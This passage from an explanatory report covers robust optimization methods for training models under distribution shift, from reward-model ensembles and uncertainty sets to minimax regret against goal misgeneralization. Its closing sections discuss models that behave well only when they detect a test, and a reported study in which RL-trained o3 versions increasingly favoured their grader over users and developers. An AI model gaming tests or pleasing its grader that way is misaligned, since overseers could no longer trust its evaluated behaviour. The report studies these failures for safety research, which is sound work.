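If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The robust reward falls in proportion to the variance of the scores. It approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. Earlier researchers had used the average, the lowest score and the average minus a multiple of the variance as separate rules of thumb.

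Suppose ten reward models score two responses. Eight give the first response a 2 and two give it a 0, while all ten give the second a 1.3. The first has the higher average, 1.6, but with β = 1 its robust reward is only 1.18, so the second ranks higher. The normal formula gives 1.28 and the same ranking. With β = 0.1, the exact robust reward is 0.16, but the normal formula gives −1.6, well below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues note this failure but still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores when β is small. Even the variance is hard to estimate from few models, with a typical error of about 71% for five.

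The paper contains no experiments. Its formula relies on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong. If all ten overrate long answers, the variance is small and the reward for those answers stays high. Pessimism is also a choice, because a Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the reward where it is uncertain.

### Three kinds of change at once

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines three uncertainty sets in one method. The first lets the shares of groups, such as users with different preferences, change by a limited amount. The second uses a Wasserstein ball to allow shifts in the numerical representations of prompts. The third lets the adversary flip each preference label with probability up to s. Each set has its own radius, and the response pairs stay fixed.

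The third set changes the loss for a pair with margin m to

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+s\,(m)_+.$$

A larger margin m always lowers the loss in ordinary preference optimization, but the new loss is lowest at m = log((1 − s)/s), which is 4.6 for s = 1% and 2.9 for s = 5%. Unlike Kim and colleagues' chi-square ball, this set protects the model even when each pair has only one yes-or-no label.

The algorithm moves the prompts by gradient ascent with a fixed penalty on movement, as Sinha and colleagues did, and also limits how far each prompt can move. It then raises the weights of groups with high loss and updates the model.

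Jian and Yang built test shifts to match the three sets. They changed the shares of six automatically formed groups, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, and changed the reward that determined the preferred response. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters:

| What the adversary may change | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three shifts |
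|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (DPO) | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Group shares | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| Prompts | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Labels | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| All three | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

The prompt adversary was the best of the three single adversaries in every column and accounted for most of the combined method's gain. If the gains came from matching the uncertainty set to the shift, the group adversary should have helped most when group shares changed, and the label adversary when preferences changed. The combined method also raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 85.1% on data with no shift, a larger gain than under any shift. The prompt adversary therefore probably works as a general regularizer here.

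The choice of model also matters. An earlier Wasserstein method outperformed DPO under all the shifts with Qwen but mostly did worse than DPO with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Jian and Yang compared their method with DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using six general tests that they did not build around their sets. With s = 0.5%, their method scored 79.6% on following instructions, compared with 75.4% for DPO, and the other five scores differed by at most 1.2 points.

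## Uncertainty sets as assumptions about deployment (to December 2026)

Although some robust methods for language models helped under shifts outside their uncertainty sets, no guarantee covers such shifts. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to decide before deployment which changes the set should contain. The main sets compare as follows:

| Uncertainty set | Changes it admits | Changes it excludes | What the user must know |
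|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean and variance | Any distribution with these two values | A new mean or variance | The mean and variance in deployment |
| Divergence ball or CVaR | Any limited reweighting of recorded examples | New examples | How far the weights can rise, and that few labels are wrong |
| Wasserstein ball | Small movements of many examples or large movements of a few | Large movements of many examples | Which changes are easy and how large they get |
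| Input distribution only | More or fewer examples of each kind of input | Changes in how labels depend on inputs | That the label relation will hold |
| Named groups | Any mixture of the groups | New groups and changes within a group | Group labels for the training data |
| Labels only | Wrong or disputed labels | New inputs or a new mix of inputs | How unreliable the labels are |
| Learned adversary | Whatever the adversary's network can represent | Everything else | A suitable network and training settings |

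The last column is the hardest to fill in. The transport cost of a Wasserstein ball is an assumption about what will change. Input-only sets assume that only the distribution of inputs will change, and this assumption failed in most of the large accuracy drops in the study of tabular shifts.

Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suggest choosing the uncertainty set according to what is wrong with the data. For measurement noise with a known upper limit, they suggest a Wasserstein ball in which no example moves farther than that limit. For outliers, they suggest a total variation ball whose radius reflects the share of outliers. For data from a different population, they suggest a Wasserstein ball based on squared distance, with a radius that reflects the size of the difference.

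A small hospital may have a few records of its own and many from a large medical center with different patients. Şen and colleagues build an uncertainty set around each source and keep only the distributions in both. If a patient average is between 90 and 110 in one set and between 105 and 125 in the other, only values from 105 to 110 remain, whereas a single set enclosing both sources would run from 90 to 125. The intersection reduces over-pessimism, but it excludes the true distribution if any set's radius is too small. With many Wasserstein balls in many dimensions, even checking whether any distribution lies in all of them is NP-hard, so Şen and colleagues minimize an upper bound on the robust loss instead. When they trained a classifier from noisy averages and histograms, their method roughly halved the gap to the best achievable loss compared with a single set.

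### Choosing the radius

Duchi and Namkoong regard how to choose the divergence and radius as an open theoretical question. In practice, they advise deliberately splitting the available data into validation sets that differ, and keeping the settings that do well across them. One can sort the examples by label or loss, or use a separate dataset from a group on which models tend to do badly. The differences within the existing data then stand in for the unknown difference between training and deployment.

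In the two-group example, a random validation set has about 10% minority examples and favors model A. Suppose the data come from several regions and the minority's share is 20% in one of them. In that region, A errs on 12% of examples and B on 11%, so validating on the worst region favors B. If the share never exceeds 12%, A has the lower error in every region. This kind of validation measures how much the data have varied so far, which is useful if future variation will be similar. Sorting examples by loss adds another risk, because mislabeled examples collect in the hardest validation set and can make an over-pessimistic model look good.

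The choice of radius may matter less than using some robustness at all. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) varies the radius for agents that must coordinate in a simulated game. Without a shift, the average return was 0.366 after ordinary training and between about 0.33 and 0.35 with a positive radius. Under a large shift in how the game responds to actions, the average return was 0.037 after ordinary training, 0.214 with a radius of 0.1 and 0.254 with a radius of 0.2. Most of the gain came from raising the radius from zero to 0.1. The experiment used three random seeds and tested the agents on the kind of shift they had trained against, so it provides little evidence about sets designed for the wrong kind of shift.

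Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, offer a compromise for users who find the worst case too implausible. They minimize

$$(1-w)\cdot\text{average loss}+w\cdot\text{robust loss},$$

with a weight w between 0 and 1. This is again a robust problem, over a smaller set in which every distribution is a mixture of the training distribution and one from the original set. With the 50% limit on the minority's share, the objective is 8.5 + 14w for A and 10.5 + 2w for B, so the choice switches to B at w = 1/6. The weight works like a probability that the adversary gets to act at all. Users who can't judge the radius may find it easier to judge this number, but they still have to choose the original set.

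### Robust satisficing

Li and colleagues, who bounded the loss of a robust model on a given deployment distribution, also compare DRO with a method that needs no radius. In *robust satisficing*, the user names an acceptable loss τ on the training data. The method then looks for the model with the smallest k that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \tau+k\,W(P,Q)\quad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

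The method considers every distribution, but permits more loss the farther a distribution is from the training data. In the two-group example, suppose distance is the rise in the minority's share. A target of 9% rules out B, because B errs on 10.5% of the training distribution. A target of 10.5% admits both models. If the share rises by 90 points, to 100%, A's error reaches 40% and B's reaches 15%. A therefore needs a k of 0.33 points of error per point of share, while B needs only 0.05, so the method selects B. The user has specified how much training accuracy to give up without specifying how far the share could rise.

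DRO and robust satisficing reduce different factors in Li and colleagues' bounds. DRO shortens the distance to the deployment distribution. Robust satisficing keeps the full distance and replaces L, the limit on how fast the loss can change, with the smaller k, but it also adds a penalty that grows with τ.

If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, DRO compares favorably because the user can set the radius to that size. If the direction is known and the user badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can have the better bound. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a planner who places stock at several locations and later pays for transfers and emergency orders. The planner knows that demand will rise but not by how much. When initial stock was cheap, robust satisficing had the lower total cost if the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage narrowed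 as initial stock became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the planner overestimated the rise.

Li and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for a class of convex problems, one can choose τ and the radius so that both methods give the same decision. For these problems, the choice between the methods depends on which of the two numbers the user can judge better.

### Matching the budget to a measured shift

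*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to set such a budget for *prediction sets* rather than for training. A prediction set contains every answer whose score, a measure of how badly the answer fits, is below a threshold. The set should contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. One of the paper's models of shift allows every score to move by up to ε and a further share ρ of the scores to change by any amount. The safe threshold for 90% coverage is then ε plus the (0.9 + ρ) quantile of the calibration scores.

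For example, suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a shift raises all of them by 0.5. With no budget, coverage falls from 90% to 78%. With ε = 0.5, it returns to exactly 90%. With ε = 1.5, it is 99%, but the lists contain many more wrong answers.

Their image experiments include ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with artificial blur, noise and other corruptions, and match the budget to the shift. This is possible because the researchers have both the clean and the corrupted images. A developer with enough deployment examples to measure the shift could often train on them as well.

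### Why one distribution cannot reveal the shift

Suppose again that every training photograph shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. In one future, backgrounds stop matching the birds. In another, poor cameras blur the birds so that shape becomes misleading, while backgrounds stay reliable. Model S classifies birds by shape, so it is always right in the first future and always wrong in the second. Model B classifies them by background, so its results are reversed.

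The training distribution is the same in both futures, so a learner picks S with the same probability s in each. Its expected error is 1 − s in the first future and s in the second, which averages to 50% for every learning rule and sample size. Li and colleagues also note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training sample.

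Cross-validation cannot determine which model to use, because both score perfectly on held-out photographs of the same kind. A person can choose between them using outside knowledge, for instance that a bird keeps its shape when it flies inland. The choice can also be based on records from several places, a history of earlier shifts or a few labeled examples from deployment. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* uses an automatic search to choose among robust methods and their strengths. Suitable combinations often beat the best single method, but the search can only select for protection against changes that its validation data contain.

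### Regret and misgeneralized goals

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system capably pursues an unintended goal in new situations because that goal led to nearly the same behavior in training as the intended one. In the maze where the cheese almost always lies in one corner, reaching the corner is such a *proxy goal*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines which training objectives rule out this failure.

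Minimizing the worst loss can fail to correct an agent's mistakes when one of the possible environments is unsolvable. For example, an agent might face three mazes, with the cheese in the corner of the first, elsewhere in the second, and behind an impassable wall in the third. An agent that seeks cheese earns returns of 1, 1 and 0, while an agent that seeks the corner earns 1, 0 and 0. Both have a worst return of 0, so an adversary that minimizes return can keep choosing the third maze, where neither agent can improve. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return, so both agents have zero regret in that maze. The highest regret across the three mazes is 0 for the cheese seeker and 1 for the corner seeker. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore chooses the second maze for the corner seeker, and training there can correct its mistake.

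The paper proves two theorems about agents that are only approximately optimal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Call a maze *distinguishing* if some agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly falls more than C short of the best true return there. Suppose such mazes make up a share α of training and β of deployment, and the proxy goal does no harm in the others. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best average return and α is at most ε, it may accept an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. This can happen because failing completely on a share α of the mazes lowers the average return by at most α. For example, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8, an agent within 0.02 of the best training return can fall more than 0.8 short of the best true return in deployment.

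The second theorem concerns an agent whose highest regret is within ε of the minimum. Because the agent observes the maze, an ideal agent could act optimally in each one, so the minimum is zero. The agent's regret is therefore at most ε on any mixture of the available mazes, whether the adversary chooses that mixture or it occurs in the real world. If the agent cannot see the whole maze, the bound also includes the regret that even the best single agent cannot avoid. A weaker adversary loosens the bound in proportion to its shortfall.

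The designers don't need to identify the proxy goal or specify it to the adversary. But they must be able to train in mazes that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal, and the reward in those mazes must correctly reflect the true goal. The second condition is hard to meet because reward functions are often wrong in the unusual cases that a regret adversary selects.

### Where regret training worked and failed

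The experiments used three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. This world had many chests and few keys in training, so collecting every key made sense, but it had many keys and few chests in testing.

Ordinary training drew mazes at random. One regret method stored the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trained on those. A second, ACCEL, also made small random edits to stored mazes. In the cheese-in-the-corner and keys tasks, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough for them to pursue the right goal. All the regret methods succeeded in the corner task at 1%, and some at lower shares.

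ACCEL with an exact calculation of each maze's highest possible return gave the best results. It avoided the wrong goal in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. This calculation is possible in a small maze but seldom in a realistic task. The practical alternative estimates regret as the highest return the agent has achieved in that maze minus its current return. If the best possible return is 1, but the agent earns 0.2 and has never earned more, the estimated regret is 0 instead of the true 0.8.

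This error seems to explain the failure with keys and chests. High returns rarely occur by chance when there are few chests, so the estimates understated the regret of the mazes that mattered. ACCEL with estimated regret then did worse than ordinary training, because it could edit mazes and so followed the wrong estimates further.

The regret methods also failed when distinguishing mazes were too rare to enter the store. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original training mazes included no distinguishing ones. This protection came from the researchers' choice of edits, much as a Wasserstein ball's protection comes from its transport cost.

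### Situations that resemble nothing in training

For a capable AI system, the hardest shifts may be ones that nobody could express as a change to the training data. For example, a maze generator can move the cheese, but no setting produces a maze in which the agent can send email. That situation lies outside the space of mazes, so an uncertainty set over mazes would not include it, however large the radius.

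Li and colleagues' bound also covers distributions outside the set, but it loosens by L for each unit of distance from the set. This helps if the new situations are slightly beyond the old ones and the loss changes gradually. But an agent's behavior can change abruptly when a new action becomes available, which makes L so large that the bound is useless. The regret theorem doesn't extend to new kinds of situations either, since it covers all mixtures of the specified situations and nothing else. Developers can add new kinds of situations to the simulator, but they first have to think of them or build a generator that can produce them.

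### Systems that change the data they meet

In *performative prediction*, the model's own predictions influence the deployment distribution, which this report has so far treated as external to the model. Hashimoto and colleagues' example of users who leave a service that works badly for them is one case.

Suppose a website predicts how many views each video will get and promotes those with high predictions. Without promotion, videos average 10,000 views, and each thousand predicted views adds another 500. A model trained on unpromoted videos predicts 10,000, so the average rises to 15,000. Retraining raises the prediction to 15,000 and the average to 17,500. With further retraining, both approach 20,000, the point at which they agree.

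Optimizing over a robust set around the original data does not give this answer. With squared loss and a Wasserstein ball based on squared distance, the robust prediction is 10 at every radius, because the adversary can move the data up as easily as down. To find 20, the learner needs a model of how viewers respond. If each additional thousand views brought in more than another thousand, retraining would never converge.

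Robust training can still help when the system changes only the shares of known groups. In the user-retention model, covering both groups kept either from dwindling. But the required radius depends on how strongly people react, and they can react much more strongly to a widely used system than to the pilot version that supplied the data.

### Systems that recognize a test

A capable model may also detect whether it is being tested. Suppose it behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise. If every situation available to the adversary contains signs of a test, the model has low loss under every distribution in the uncertainty set, and even a stronger adversary will not find the bad behavior. The deployment distribution differs only in lacking those signs, which were always present in training.

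The adversary can increase the loss when the model recognizes tests imperfectly. If the model mistakes 1% of tests for real use, its average loss might be only 1%, but an adversary who can make examples up to 20 times as probable raises that to 20%. Training can then reduce the loss by teaching the model either to behave well in real use or to recognize those tests too. The robust loss falls in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

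Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, documented a related trait in a report on OpenAI's alignment blog. They tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader instead of doing the intended task. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, then used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

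This shows why good behavior under grading may be weak evidence, since a model that optimizes for its grader's approval will do well under every distribution that includes a grader. It does not show a model recognizing a test. The effect may depend on the model or the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

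### More varied training

Training on a wider variety of situations may not remove such traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coworkers, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favors strategies that work across all environments, such as seeking reward.

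Diverse training could favor reward-seeking because a strategy that works in every environment gets more updates than a specialized skill. If 1,000 training updates are split evenly across ten unrelated environments, a skill that works in only one gets 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them gets 1,000. With 100 environments, the specialized skill gets only ten. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is diverse enough. On logarithmic scales, the boundary relating initial rarity to the diversity required is close to a straight line. Useful general skills, such as careful reasoning, would benefit in the same way.

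The prediction concerns the variety of training environments and assumes no uncertainty set or adversary, so it is not a result about robust optimization. Worst-case training might increase that variety by bringing in rare situations or reduce it by concentrating on a few hard ones. The prediction is still a reason to doubt that a wider uncertainty set is always safer, because a model that does well everywhere in the set may be doing so for the reward.

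### What worst-case training can still do

Ordinary training has the same three limits. It omits the same situations, ignores the model's influence on its data, and rewards good behavior in tests the model can recognize. These limits are therefore reasons to add other safeguards, but not reasons to prefer training on the average loss.

Worst-case training has its clearest advantage when situations that reveal a wrong goal exist in training but are rare. An adversary can find them even if nobody has specified the wrong goal in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* argues that this advantage could grow with capability, because a more capable system can also be a better adversary and construct revealing situations that people would miss. That would ease the first limit, but only if the reward in the new situations is right.

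The paper also repeats a warning from earlier work that making a system more competent under shift without correcting its goal can make the outcome worse. In the maze example, the adversary has to move the cheese to correct the agent's goal. An adversary that only makes mazes harder to navigate would produce an agent that reaches the wrong corner more reliably.
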